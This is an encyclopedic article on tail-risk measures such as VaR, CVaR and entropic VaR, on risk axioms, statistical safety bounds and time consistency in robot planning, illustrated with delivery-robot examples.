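# Tail-risk measures and probabilistic safety bounds in learning-based robotics

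## Random costs, tail risk and confidence

Tail-risk measures and probabilistic safety bounds are mathematical tools for judging how badly and how often a robot may fail. A tail-risk measure summarises a robot's worst outcomes in one number, which a designer can then try to keep small. A probabilistic safety bound is a statement, based on a limited number of trials, about failures that nobody has yet observed, and it has a known chance of being wrong. Both matter most for robots that act on rules learned from data, because an engineer usually cannot tell from such a rule what the robot will do in a new situation.

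### From one policy to many costs

A policy is the rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does. In learning-based robotics it is often a neural network. A rollout is one complete run of a policy, simulated or real. The cost is a number that scores the rollout, with higher being worse. Designers choose a cost that suits the job, such as energy used, minutes late, or 1 for a collision and 0 for none. For a robot moving among obstacles, *Risk-Aware Robotics*, a survey of the field by Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), uses the negative of the smallest distance to any obstacle, so a closer pass has a higher cost.

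The same policy does not produce the same cost on every rollout. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, explain this with a simple model in which the robot's current state, the policy's action and a random disturbance together determine the next state at each step. The disturbance might be a gust of wind, uneven ground or smoke in front of a camera. The cost of a rollout, Z, is the sum of the costs at every step and a final cost for where the robot ends up. For safety problems, the largest single cost along the way can replace the sum. Z is random because the disturbances are random, and some policies add randomness by sampling their actions.

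The distribution of costs therefore depends on both the policy and the conditions in which it runs, so an evaluation has to specify those conditions. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) assumes a probability distribution over real-world environments and defines a policy's performance as the mean over that distribution. Each test takes place in an environment drawn independently from it. In a laboratory, someone has to arrange that independence. In *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a study of memory in robot policies, an operator reset and randomised the scene before every real-world rollout, and the analysis treated each rollout as an independent trial.

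### Mean, maximum, VaR and CVaR

The most familiar summary of a random cost is its expected value, the mean over all possible rollouts. The worst case is the largest cost that can occur. Planning against the worst case has worked very well in aerospace, according to Wang and Chapman, but it needs trustworthy bounds on the disturbances and may produce a policy too cautious to use. Akella and colleagues give the example of a rescue robot in a collapsed building, which may find no acceptable path through the rubble if it plans against the worst case, but may enter a spot that ends the mission if it plans for the average.

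Value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR) lie between these extremes. Both depend on a tail level α, the fraction of outcomes counted as the worst; a smaller α means more caution. VaR is the smallest number that the cost exceeds with probability at most α. CVaR is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes.

Suppose a delivery robot has ten equally likely costs, in minutes of delay: 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 10 and 40. With α = 0.2, the tail consists of the two worst costs. The mean is 7.1. The VaR is the smallest cost that is exceeded with probability at most 20%, which is 5, because two of the ten costs exceed 5 and three exceed 4. The CVaR is the average of 10 and 40, which is 25. If the worst cost were 400 instead of 40, the mean would rise to 43.1 and the CVaR to 205, but the VaR would still be 5.

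| Summary of the cost (α = 0.2) | Worst outcome 40 | Worst outcome 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.1 | 43.1 |
| VaR | 5 | 5 |
| CVaR | 25 | 205 |
| Maximum | 40 | 400 |

VaR does not change when losses beyond it grow, because it only marks where the tail begins. In *Expected Shortfall*, whose title is another name for CVaR, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) describe VaR as the minimum loss in the worst cases and CVaR as the expected loss in those cases. They found it strange that people in finance mostly asked for the minimum.

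Lowering α from 1 raises CVaR from the mean to the maximum. With α = 1, CVaR includes every outcome and equals the mean, 7.1. With α = 0.5 it is 12.4, and with α = 0.1 it includes only the worst cost, 40.

A limit on the mean is thus a much weaker requirement than the same limit on the tail. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) applies the same cost budget to both, with α = 0.1, and notes that a policy can meet the limit on the mean but exceed the limit on the tail. In the delivery example, the robot would meet a budget of 10 on the mean but not on the CVaR. A tail limit still allows individual runs to exceed it. This robot meets a budget of 25 on the CVaR at α = 0.2, even though one delivery in ten is 40 minutes late. The same paper reports task performance alongside the tail cost, because a robot can also lower its cost by ceasing to work.

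When the cost is only 0 or 1, CVaR adds little information beyond the probability of failure, p. If p is no larger than α, the CVaR is p/α, which is a rescaling of p. CVaR is more useful when failures differ in severity.

### Calculating CVaR as a minimum

The definition of CVaR seems to require finding the VaR first and averaging beyond it afterwards. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, a paper on financial portfolios, showed that a single minimisation does both:

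CVaR(Z) = minimum over z of { z + E[(Z − z)⁺] / α }

Here E is the expected value, z is a trial threshold, and (Z − z)⁺ is the amount by which the cost Z exceeds z, or zero if it does not. Raising z by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and lowers the second by the same amount multiplied by P(Z > z)/α. The total therefore falls as long as more than a fraction α of the outcomes lies above z, and stops falling once that fraction has dropped to α. The value of z at that point is the VaR.

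In the delivery example, the expression equals 35.5 at z = 0 and 25.5 at z = 4. At z = 5 the excesses are 5 and 35, their mean over all ten outcomes is 4, and the expression is 5 + 4/0.2 = 25. It stays at 25 up to z = 10 and then rises, reaching 26 at z = 12. Any threshold from 5 to 10 gives the minimum, and the smallest of these, 5, is the VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that the smallest minimizing threshold is the VaR in general.

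The formula is useful to roboticists because it requires only an expectation, which they can approximate by averaging over sampled rollouts. An optimiser can also adjust the robot's decision and the threshold z together. If the cost is a convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) function of the decision, this joint problem is also convex, so any local minimum is a global one. The formula still holds for a neural-network policy, but the cost is generally not convex in the network's parameters, so an optimiser may settle on a suboptimal solution.

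Many texts, including that of Akella and colleagues, describe CVaR as the expected cost given that the cost is at least the VaR. This is correct for continuous costs, which Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed in their first paper, but it can be wrong for discrete ones. For the delivery robot, it averages 5, 10 and 40 to get 18.3 instead of the correct 25, because it includes three of the ten outcomes in a tail that should contain two. Acerbi and Tasche's definition corrects this by subtracting the contribution of the surplus probability. Rockafellar and Uryasev covered discrete losses in a follow-up, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, and stressed in its abstract how common finite samples and scenarios are in applications. Discrete costs also arise in robotics, where collision counts are discrete and so is any batch of recorded rollouts. The minimum formula gives the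 correct answer for both continuous and discrete costs.

### The tail level α and the error probability δ

So far the ten costs and their probabilities were known. A real experimenter sees only some rollouts, so a statistical bound computed from them may be false. The error probability δ is the chance, over the random draw of the data, that the procedure produces a false bound, and the confidence is 1 − δ. The tail level α, by contrast, determines which outcomes count. An engineer chooses it before any test, and more data does not change it.

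The delivery robot example shows how much α and δ can differ. Suppose an experimenter who does not know the cost distribution runs ten independent rollouts, averages the two highest costs, and reports the result as an upper bound on the CVaR at α = 0.2. The true CVaR is 25. In about 35% of such experiments (0.9 to the tenth power), the cost of 40 never occurs, so the reported bound is at most 10. The bound is also too low when 40 occurs once and 10 never occurs. Together, these cases make the bound false about 48% of the time, so δ is about 0.48 although α is 0.2. A sound bound adds a margin to the sample value, large enough to reduce δ to 0.05 or 0.01, and the margin shrinks as the number of rollouts grows.

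In the statement "with 95% confidence, the worst 10% of rollouts cost at most 30 on average", α is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. The 95% confidence means that if many laboratories repeated the whole experiment and each calculated a limit in the same way, at most about one in twenty of those limits would be too low. It does not mean that 95% of rollouts cost less than 30.

Estimating even a simple success rate takes many trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robot policies, puts the 95% confidence interval after ten episodes of one task at about ±30 percentage points for a policy that succeeds half the time, and ±19 points for one that succeeds nine times in ten. The second interval extends past 100%, a sign that the usual approximation is unreliable with so few trials, and there are better methods for bounding a failure rate. With 100 episodes, the intervals narrow to about ±10 and ±6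 points. Tail averages are harder to estimate because most rollouts never reach the tail. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* evaluates each policy on 100 episodes and estimates the CVaR at α = 0.1 from the ten most costly. At α = 0.01, the estimate would depend on a single episode.

Inconsistent notation adds to the confusion. Rockafellar and Uryasev write β for 1 − α, so their usual values of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 correspond to tail levels of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. Akella and colleagues write β for α itself and call it a "confidence level", although it is not one in the statistical sense. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* uses α for the error probability of its interval, which is δ here. Readers therefore have to check whether "α = 0.05" in a robotics paper is a tail level or an error probability.

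### What the robot does not know

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that more data would not remove, such as the variation in how a wheel slips on loose gravel. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that more data would reduce. For example, a robot that has never driven on gravel may estimate its average wheel slip there poorly. A predicted cost distribution can mix the two, so a high CVaR alone is not enough to tell whether the terrain is dangerous or just unfamiliar.

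Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced the data and those in which the robot operates, as when a policy tested on dry floors is used on wet ones. Neither α nor δ accounts for it. A δ of 0.05 covers only the chance of drawing an unrepresentative set of rollouts from the test conditions. Risk calculated from a model has the same limit. *RCSP* (2026), a method for navigating among moving obstacles, samples possible futures from a model and averages the riskiest fraction α of them. The paper calls the result model-conditional and does not claim safety in the true environment if the model is wrong.

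### Origins in control and finance

Engineers were adjusting control for risk well before CVaR existed. In 1972, Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* replaced the expected reward of a sequence of decisions with the certain reward that a decision-maker of constant risk sensitivity would consider equivalent. In terms of cost, the quantity to minimise is (1/γ) log E[exp(γZ)], where a positive γ expresses aversion to risk. The exponential gives large costs extra weight. For small γ, the quantity is close to the mean plus γ/2 times the variance. Researchers soon extended the idea to linear systems with Gaussian noise, and by Wang and Chapman's account it remained the usual choice in risk-averse control until the early 2000s. Its weakness is that γ is harder to interpret than CVaR's α, which is a fraction of outcomes.

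The tail measures came from banking. Acerbi and Tasche recall that essentially all banks and regulators had adopted VaR by the late 1990s, just as mathematicians were setting out axioms for a sensible risk measure, which VaR turned out to violate. CVaR satisfies these axioms, and Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula made it practical to optimise. A relative of VaR had appeared in machine learning as early as 1994, in work by Heger that Wang and Chapman cite, but CVaR spread through research on autonomous systems only after its theory had been worked out in finance. Its interpretation carries over directly when the cost of a rollout replaces the loss on a portfolio. However, a robot acts many times in succession and can change course after each new observation, which has no counterpart in the portfolio problem.

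## Which measure of risk a robot should use

CVaR is one way to turn a random cost into a single number. An engineer could instead add the variance to the mean, use VaR, or keep the mean and raise the costs of bad outcomes by hand until the robot behaves cautiously. Raising costs by hand can quickly turn into "cost function hacking", as Majumdar and Pavone warned in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017). They proposed starting with the properties that any sensible risk measure should have, as mathematicians had done in finance, and then checking which measures have them.

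### Six axioms for a risk measure

To give risk a concrete meaning, Majumdar and Pavone imagine a Robot Certification Agency. Before a robot starts work, its owner must leave a deposit large enough to satisfy the agency that the owner can pay for fuel, delays, repairs and accidents. The risk ρ(Z) of a random cost Z is the size of this deposit, so costs have to be in money. A risk-neutral agency would ask for the mean cost, and an extremely cautious one for the largest possible cost. Whatever its attitude, they argue, the agency should obey six axioms:

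- Monotonicity: if Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′). If one robot car costs less than another in sunshine and also in rain, its deposit must not be higher.
- Translation invariance: ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c for any fixed amount c. A toll of 20 that a delivery robot pays on every trip adds 20 to the deposit.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(bZ) = bρ(Z) for any b ≥ 0. Counting a robot's repair bills in cents instead of dollars multiplies the deposit by 100.
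- Subadditivity: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′). Two robots working at the same time need no more than the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other fails.
- Comonotone additivity: if Z and Z′ always rise and fall together, then ρ(Z + Z′) = ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′). Two robots that always slip on the same icy days get no discount.
- Law invariance: if Z and Z′ have the same distribution, then ρ(Z) = ρ(Z′). If sun and rain are equally likely, a robot that costs 1 in sunshine and 10 in rain is as risky as one that costs 10 in sunshine and 1 in rain.

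Monotonicity, translation invariance, positive homogeneity and subadditivity together define coherent risk measures, which Artzner and colleagues introduced in finance in 1999. A measure that satisfies all six axioms is a distortion risk measure. The axioms concern a single assessment of the total cost. A robot that reassesses its risk during a run also needs time consistency, meaning that its successive assessments agree.

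| Measure | Axioms it violates |
|---|---|
| Mean, maximum, CVaR | None |
| VaR | Subadditivity |
| Mean plus semi-deviation (the spread of above-average costs) | Comonotone additivity |
| Howard and Matheson's exponential criterion | Positive homogeneity, subadditivity, comonotone additivity |
| Mean plus variance | Monotonicity, positive homogeneity, subadditivity, comonotone additivity |

The table follows Majumdar and Pavone except in its last row. They list law invariance as the only property that mean-variance satisfies, but it also satisfies translation invariance, because adding a constant to the cost raises the mean by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged.

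The axioms do not require caution, since the mean satisfies all of them. What they do is narrow the choice to a family with a simple structure. By a theorem that Majumdar and Pavone take from Föllmer and Schied's textbook on stochastic finance, a measure satisfies all six axioms exactly when it is a weighted average of CVaRs at different tail levels:

ρ(Z) = ∫ CVaR_α(Z) ν(dα)

The weights ν are non-negative and add up to 1. Putting all the weight on one α gives CVaR at that level, and putting it all on α = 1 gives the mean. For the delivery robot with a mean delay of 7.1 minutes and a CVaR of 25 minutes at α = 0.2, equal weights on the two give 16.05 minutes. A mixture suits a designer who also cares about ordinary running costs, which do not affect CVaR when they lie below the tail.

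In finance, the same family is called spectral risk measures. *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (Eom and Ersal, 2026) uses them for vehicle planning. A spectral risk measure ranks the possible costs from lowest to highest and averages them with weights that never decrease as the cost rises. CVaR gives equal weight to every cost in the tail and none to the rest. The Wang measure, which the paper also covers, has weights that rise smoothly.

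The mean of a non-negative cost Z is the area under the curve P(Z > z). A distortion risk measure distorts these probabilities with a concave function g, where g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1, before taking the area. For CVaR, g(p) = min(1, p/α), which multiplies probabilities below α by 1/α. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures* (2024) credits the idea to Yaari (1987).

### Where mean-variance and VaR go wrong

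Mean-variance is popular in robotics, and Majumdar and Pavone show with two controllers how it can mislead. Four disturbances are equally likely:

| | Cost under each disturbance | Mean | Variance | Mean + variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller π | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Controller π′ | 2, 2, 3, 4 | 2.75 | 0.6875 | 3.4375 |

A robot that minimises mean plus variance would choose controller π′ over π, even though π′ is never better and is worse under one disturbance. Raising the lowest cost from 1 to 2 brings it closer to the other costs, which lowers the variance by more than it raises the mean. This happens because variance penalises unusually good outcomes as well as bad ones. Giving the variance a smaller weight prevents the mistake only if the weight is below about 0.44.

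Their example against VaR has three outcomes with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The first option costs 1, 2 or 3, and the second costs 1, 1.99 or 10¹⁰. At α = 0.3, the VaR doesn't reflect how large the last cost is, because that outcome has a probability of only 0.2. The VaRs are 2 and 1.99, so the robot picks the second option. The CVaR is about 2.7 for the first option and 6.7 billion for the second.

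No axiom rules out this choice. The axiom VaR violates is subadditivity, as a robot with two independent faults shows. Each fault occurs with probability 4% and costs 100, and α is 0.05. Each fault alone has a VaR of 0, since it occurs less than 5% of the time. The probability of at least one fault is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the VaR of the total cost is 100. An engineer who checked each component separately against a 5% limit would approve both, even though the whole robot exceeds that limit.

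The CVaR of the total, by contrast, is less than the sum of the CVaRs of the two faults. For one fault, four of the worst five percentage points cost 100 and the fifth costs nothing, so the CVaR is 80. For the total, both faults occur with probability 0.16% and cost 200 together, and the other 4.84 points of the tail cost 100, so the CVaR is 103.2, compared with a sum of 160. If the two faults always occurred together, the CVaR of the total would be exactly 160, because CVaR is additive for comonotone costs.

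### Risk as a worst-case expectation

Every coherent measure can also take a dual form:

ρ(Z) = maximum over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[Z]

Q is a probability distribution over the same outcomes, and the risk envelope 𝒬 is a fixed set of such distributions. One can picture an adversary who replaces the model's probabilities with whichever distribution in 𝒬 gives the highest mean cost.

For CVaR, the adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives the set of distributions this allows. In the delivery example at α = 0.2, each of the ten costs has probability 0.1, and the adversary can raise any of these probabilities to 0.5. The mean is highest when the adversary puts 0.5 on the 10-minute delay and 0.5 on the 40-minute delay, which gives the CVaR of 25 minutes. *Learning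 Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) describes CVaR more intuitively as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of size α. If any one district received a fifth of the deliveries, its mean delay could not exceed 25 minutes.

A low CVaR therefore gives some protection against an inaccurate model. The true probability of a 40-minute delay could be 50% instead of 10%, and the mean delay would still be at most 25 minutes as long as no other probability was more than five times its modelled value. But this limit applies only to the mean, so the true CVaR could be higher. If half of all deliveries were really 10 minutes late and half 40, the true CVaR at α = 0.2 would be 40 minutes.

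The dual form also does not cover outcomes that the model leaves out. In Akella and colleagues' statement of the theorem, an outcome with zero probability under the model has zero probability under every Q. If a robot's model contains no glass doors, lowering α will not make the robot more careful near them. Recorded data have the same limitation. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) notes that the CVaR of n samples equals the largest sample when α is 1/n or less. With 50 rollouts, lowering α from 0.02 to 0.001 therefore does not change the CVaR. Eom and Ersal similarly warn that misjudging the uncertainty may lead to dangerous decisions even under high risk aversion.

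### Entropic VaR

Akella and colleagues list a further tail measure beside VaR and CVaR. Ahmadi-Javid introduced entropic VaR in 2011, deriving it from the Chernoff inequality, which bounds a tail probability using an exponential. For any θ > 0,

P(Z ≥ z) ≤ E[exp(θZ)] / exp(θz)

This holds because exp(θZ)/exp(θz) is at least 1 whenever Z reaches z, and positive otherwise. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) gives the remaining steps, for rewards instead of costs. Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for z gives a threshold that the cost reaches with probability at most α, and so an upper bound on VaR. Each θ gives a different threshold. Entropic VaR is the lowest of them, the tightest bound that the inequality can yield:

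EVaR(Z) = minimum over θ > 0 of (1/θ) ln( E[exp(θZ)] / α )

Apart from the α, this is Howard and Matheson's exponential criterion. Their parameter γ was hard to interpret, but here the user sets the tail level α instead, and the minimisation determines γ. For the delivery robot at α = 0.2, the minimum lies near θ = 0.11 and the entropic VaR is about 35.1, between the CVaR of 25 and the maximum of 40.

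The name "entropic VaR" comes from its dual form. In *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"* (2015), Delbaen describes the set 𝒬 as all distributions Q whose relative entropy with respect to the model is at most ln(1/α). Relative entropy is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the ratio of Q's probability to the model's. For CVaR's adversary, this ratio is at most 1/α everywhere, so the relative entropy is never above ln(1/α). Entropic VaR's adversary can therefore choose any distribution that CVaR's can, as well as others, so entropic VaR is never lower than CVaR.

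One argument for the extra caution is that entropic VaR responds to the whole distribution. At α = 0.5, both controllers in the mean-variance example have a CVaR of 3.5 because they differ only outside the tail. The better controller has an entropic VaR of about 3.70, and the other has one of about 3.72. *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti, 2017) proved that entropic VaR makes this kind of distinction for all continuous distributions in its domain. The paper also found a computational advantage, since the size of its convex program for entropic VaR does not depend on the number of samples, while the usual linear program for CVaR grows with it.

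However, entropic VaR is defined only if E[exp(θZ)] is finite for some θ, which rules out unbounded costs with heavy tails. Delbaen also proved that it is not comonotone additive, so although it is coherent, it falls outside the class that Majumdar and Pavone recommend. Its value for two combined costs can be lower than the sum of its values for each, even when neither cost hedges the other. This seems a minor defect for a robot, particularly as entropic VaR is already higher than CVaR.

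### CVaR and chance constraints

Many planners use chance constraints instead. If the robot is safe whenever Z is at most 0, the constraint is P(Z > 0) ≤ α, which is equivalent to VaR ≤ 0. CVaR is never lower than VaR, so CVaR ≤ 0 guarantees that the chance constraint holds.

There is another way to reach the same condition, and it explains why optimisers like it. The probability P(Z > 0) is the mean of a step function, which equals 1 if Z is positive and 0 otherwise. Steps are awkward to optimise because they are not convex. For any t > 0, the ramp (1 + Z/t)⁺ lies on or above the step, so P(Z > 0) is at most the mean of the ramp. Requiring that mean to be at most α and rearranging gives

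−t + E[(Z + t)⁺] / α ≤ 0

The left-hand side is Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression with the threshold z = −t, and choosing the best t turns the condition into CVaR ≤ 0. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) traces this approach to Pintér's 1989 work, which Nemirovski and Shapiro completed in 2006. It notes that the ramp is the least conservative function that works in this approach, and that the guarantee may fail if the CVaR is only estimated from samples.

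The price is extra distance from danger. Suppose a robot's position error towards a wall is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the robot touches the wall if the error exceeds its safety margin. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti's formulas for the normal distribution give these margins at α = 0.05:

| Requirement | Margin | Margin if σ = 10 cm | Actual probability of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
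| VaR ≤ 0 (the chance constraint) | 1.645σ | 16 cm | 5% |
| CVaR ≤ 0 | 2.063σ | 21 cm | 2.0% |
| Entropic VaR ≤ 0 | 2.448σ | 24 cm | 0.7% |

For a Gaussian cost, each of the three measures is the mean plus a fixed multiple of σ. An engineer who assumes Gaussian errors could get the same margin as CVaR from a chance constraint with a 2.0% limit, so the choice among the measures matters little until the model has a more realistic tail.

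How far the CVaR margin exceeds the VaR margin depends on that tail. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) proves that if the tail is light, the excess shrinks to zero relative to the VaR margin as α approaches zero. In the Gaussian case, the CVaR margin is 25% larger than the VaR margin at α = 0.05 and 9% larger at α = 0.001. With a heavy tail, the ratio of the two margins approaches a constant above 1. For example, if the probability that a disturbance exceeds a given size falls with the cube of that size, the margin ends up 1.5 times as large as necessary. *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) reports that CVaR approximations are often too conservative in practice, but they avoid the binary variables that an exact treatment needs.

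If failure is scored simply as 1 or 0, CVaR is the wrong measure, because it only rescales the failure probability p to min(1, p/α). The condition CVaR ≤ 0 then allows no failures, whereas the chance constraint allows a fraction α. A looser limit, CVaR ≤ c with c below 1, only means p ≤ cα. CVaR can also lose information about p. At α = 0.05, a robot that fails 6% of the time and one that fails 60% of the time both have a CVaR of 1. Entropic VaR also depends only on p, but rises more steeply. At the same α, a failure probability of 1% gives a CVaR of 0.2 but an entropic VaR of about 0.77. Majumdar and Pavone accordingly consider chance constraints suitable for events such as collisions.

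### Objections to the axioms

Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt that all six axioms apply everywhere. Subadditivity and comonotone additivity concern diversification, which makes sense for a fleet of robots or a list of errands. Their counterexample is a humanoid robot whose cost is the sum of two penalties, one for leaning its torso and one for looking away from a target. The robot cannot do one task without the other, so the sum of two separate risks has no clear meaning. They leave open whether to drop both axioms for such low-level control. Subadditivity is still worth keeping there for mathematical reasons, because together with positive homogeneity it makes the risk measure convex, and therefore easier to optimise.

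The requirement that costs be in money is harder to meet. Many controllers minimise a sum of squared errors and squared motor effort, which is not an amount of money. The unit matters because CVaR averages the costs in the tail. Suppose the two worst position errors are 4 cm and 4 cm with one controller, and 1 cm and 6 cm with another. The second has the lower tail average, 3.5 cm against 4 cm. If the cost is the squared error, the first has the lower average, 16 cm² against 18.5 cm². VaR and chance constraints avoid this problem because they depend only on the order of the outcomes. They may therefore be more appropriate when a designer can rank outcomes but cannot say how much worse one is than another.

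The axioms also don't specify α, or the weights ν in a mixture. In banking, a regulator made part of this choice when the Basel Committee's 2014 guidelines replaced VaR with CVaR for market risk. Majumdar and Pavone discuss such an agency for robots only as a hypothetical, and in Eom and Ersal's planner the user still specifies the risk limit. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning a risk measure from how people judge risk in the same task, and they took first steps towards this in a separate paper. But someone would still have to decide whose judgement to use, and the owner of a delivery robot may accept a larger α than the pedestrians it passes.

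## Risk over a sequence of decisions

Because a robot can change course during a run, an engineer has to choose both a risk measure and when to apply it. Static risk applies the measure once, to the total cost of a run. Nested risk applies it at every step, to the risk of the remaining steps. The two give the same answer when the measure is the mean, but with CVaR they can lead to different behaviour, and static risk is much harder to optimise.

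### Why the usual recursion fails

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. At each step t, the robot is in a state x, such as its position and speed, and takes an action u. The next state x′ is random, with probabilities that depend only on x and u, and the robot pays a cost c(x, u, x′). Let V_t(x) be the lowest expected cost from step t to the end of the run. A planner can calculate it backwards from the last step with the Bellman recursion:

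V_t(x) = minimum over u of E[ c(x, u, x′) + V_{t+1}(x′) ]

The number of possible runs grows exponentially with their length, but the amount of computation this calculation needs grows only linearly. It works because the mean of a total can be computed from the means of its later parts. Any cost already incurred adds the same amount to every option, so the robot can ignore it when choosing.

CVaR of the total cost does not allow this. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction on time in nine runs out of ten and 10 minutes late in the tenth. From there, the main road always adds 3 minutes. A shortcut adds 1 minute nine times out of ten, but 13 minutes when its gate is shut. The shortcut has the lower mean, 2.2 minutes, so a robot that minimises mean delay takes it every time. The CVaR at α = 0.1 gives a different answer:

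| If on time | If 10 minutes late | CVaR of total delay |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | Main road | 13 |
| Main road | Shortcut | 12.2 |
| Shortcut | Main road | 13 |
| Shortcut | Shortcut | 14 |

The best policy takes the main road when the robot is on time and the shortcut when it is late. If the robot is on time, a shut gate on the shortcut would turn a good run into one of the worst. Once it is late, the run is already in the worst tenth, and the robot can only lower the average cost of those runs, which it does by taking the shortcut. The junction and the roads are the same in both cases, so the right action depends on the cost already incurred.

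Replacing the mean with CVaR in the recursion does not solve the problem. At the junction, the robot would compare a CVaR of 3 for the main road with 13 for the shortcut. It would take the main road whether or not it was late, which gives an overall CVaR of 13 instead of 12.2.

### An exact method for static CVaR

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula offers a way out, because it expresses CVaR through a mean. The lowest CVaR that any policy can achieve is

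minimum over z of { z + (1/α) · minimum over policies of E[(Z − z)⁺] }

For a fixed threshold z, the inner problem is to minimise an expected value, the mean excess over z. The Bellman recursion therefore works again, as long as the state also includes y, the cost so far:

W_t(x, y) = minimum over u of E[ W_{t+1}(x′, y + c(x, u, x′)) ]

At the end of the run, W is (y − z)⁺. The planner solves this program for each of several thresholds and keeps the best result.

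At z = 3 in the junction example, a robot that is on time has a mean excess of 0 on the main road and 1 on the shortcut. A late robot has a mean excess of 10 on the main road and 9.2 on the shortcut. If the robot takes the main road when on time and the shortcut when late, the mean excess over all runs is 0.92, and the expression equals 3 + 0.92/0.1 = 12.2. This is the minimum over all thresholds; the expression equals 32 at z = 0 and 13 at z = 12. Different thresholds can have different best policies, so in larger problems the expression may have several local minima, and the search has to cover the full range of z.

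*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) lists Bäuerle and Ott's 2011 paper among those that add the running total of cost to the state. This makes the planning problem larger. Even if a robot has finitely many states, its cost so far can take a continuous range of values, which a planner has to approximate with a grid. A grid of 1,000 values makes the table 1,000 times larger. Only the difference z − y between the threshold z and the cost so far y matters, so a planner can store that difference instead and use one table for all thresholds, but the table still has the extra dimension.

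Wang and Chapman report how long this kind of computation took in simulations of a thermostat and a stormwater system. They compared CVaR with Howard and Matheson's exponential criterion. The exponential criterion needs no extra dimension because the exponential of a sum is a product, so past costs multiply the value of every option by the same factor and do not affect the choice.

| System | Exponential criterion | CVaR |
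|---|---|---|
| Thermostat: one state variable, 12 steps, 4 cores | 2 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Stormwater: two state variables, 48 steps, 30 cores | 10 minutes | 136 hours |

The code was not designed for efficiency, so the exact ratios mean little. But a legged robot or a drone has many more than two state variables, so a table for it would be impractical even without the extra variable. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy using sampled rollouts, avoid the table.

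### Time consistency

If two plans have the same costs up to the next step and one is less risky in every state the robot might then reach, a time-consistent assessment must also rate that plan as less risky now. Static CVaR can violate this condition, as Majumdar and Pavone show with a scenario tree. In their example, a robot with only one available policy moves to one of two states, and from there to a final state with a cost. They consider the policy acceptable if the CVaR of this cost at α = 2/3 is at most 0. The policy is acceptable in both intermediate states but unacceptable at the start.

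A delivery robot with a limit of 20 minutes on the CVaR of its delay can show the same pattern. It is equally likely to be sent down road A or road B. On road A, delays of 0, 0 and 40 minutes are equally likely, and on road B the delay is always 20 minutes. At α = 2/3, CVaR is the average of the worst two-thirds of outcomes. On road A these are 40 and 0, so the CVaR is 20, and on road B it is also 20. At the start there are six equally likely outcomes, three for each road, and the worst four are 40, 20, 20 and 20, which average 25. The plan meets the limit on either road but exceeds it at the start, because the worst four outcomes include neither of road A's zeros. A plan with a certain delay of 21 minutes would be riskier on each road but less risky at the start.

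An inconsistent assessment can also make a robot abandon its own plans. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021), a study of human and animal planning, describes an agent that applies CVaR with the same α to the remaining costs at every decision, an approach called fixed CVaR. Such a robot would plan to take the shortcut if it reached the junction late, but on arriving late it would compare 13 for the shortcut with 3 for the main road and take the main road. The alternative is precommitment, in which the agent keeps to the plan that was best at the start, which it can do by changing α along the way. At the junction, a late robot would use α = 1, the mean, because all late runs are in the tail, while a robot on time would use α = 0, the worst case.

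Precommitment minimises the static CVaR, but if costs cannot be negative, a robot whose cost has already passed the threshold z becomes indifferent to risk for the rest of the run. This may be sensible when a parcel is late, but less so when the robot has just slipped towards a cliff. Majumdar and Pavone object to static risk on related grounds, arguing that a decision should not depend on scenarios that the robot knows can no longer occur. Under static CVaR it can, because z comes from the distribution of all runs, including those that the robot has already ruled out.

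### Nested risk and its price

Nested risk avoids these problems by assessing one step at a time. With costs Z₀ to Z_N and a one-step risk measure ρ_k at each step, it is

Z₀ + ρ₀( Z₁ + ρ₁( Z₂ + … + ρ_{N−1}(Z_N) … ) )

The planner starts with the risk of the last cost, adds the cost before it, takes the risk of that sum, and repeats this back to the first step. This is the Bellman recursion with a risk measure in place of the mean, and it needs only the ordinary state. The resulting measure is also time-consistent because each one-step measure is monotone, meaning that lowering the risk in every next state cannot raise the risk now. Majumdar and Pavone add that, under mild conditions, every time-consistent measure has this form.

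For the delivery robot that may take road A or B, the CVaR is 20 on each road, so the nested CVaR at the start is also 20. The plan is therefore acceptable at the start as well as on each road. The static CVaR is higher, at 25, so a limit on nested risk does not guarantee the same limit on static risk.

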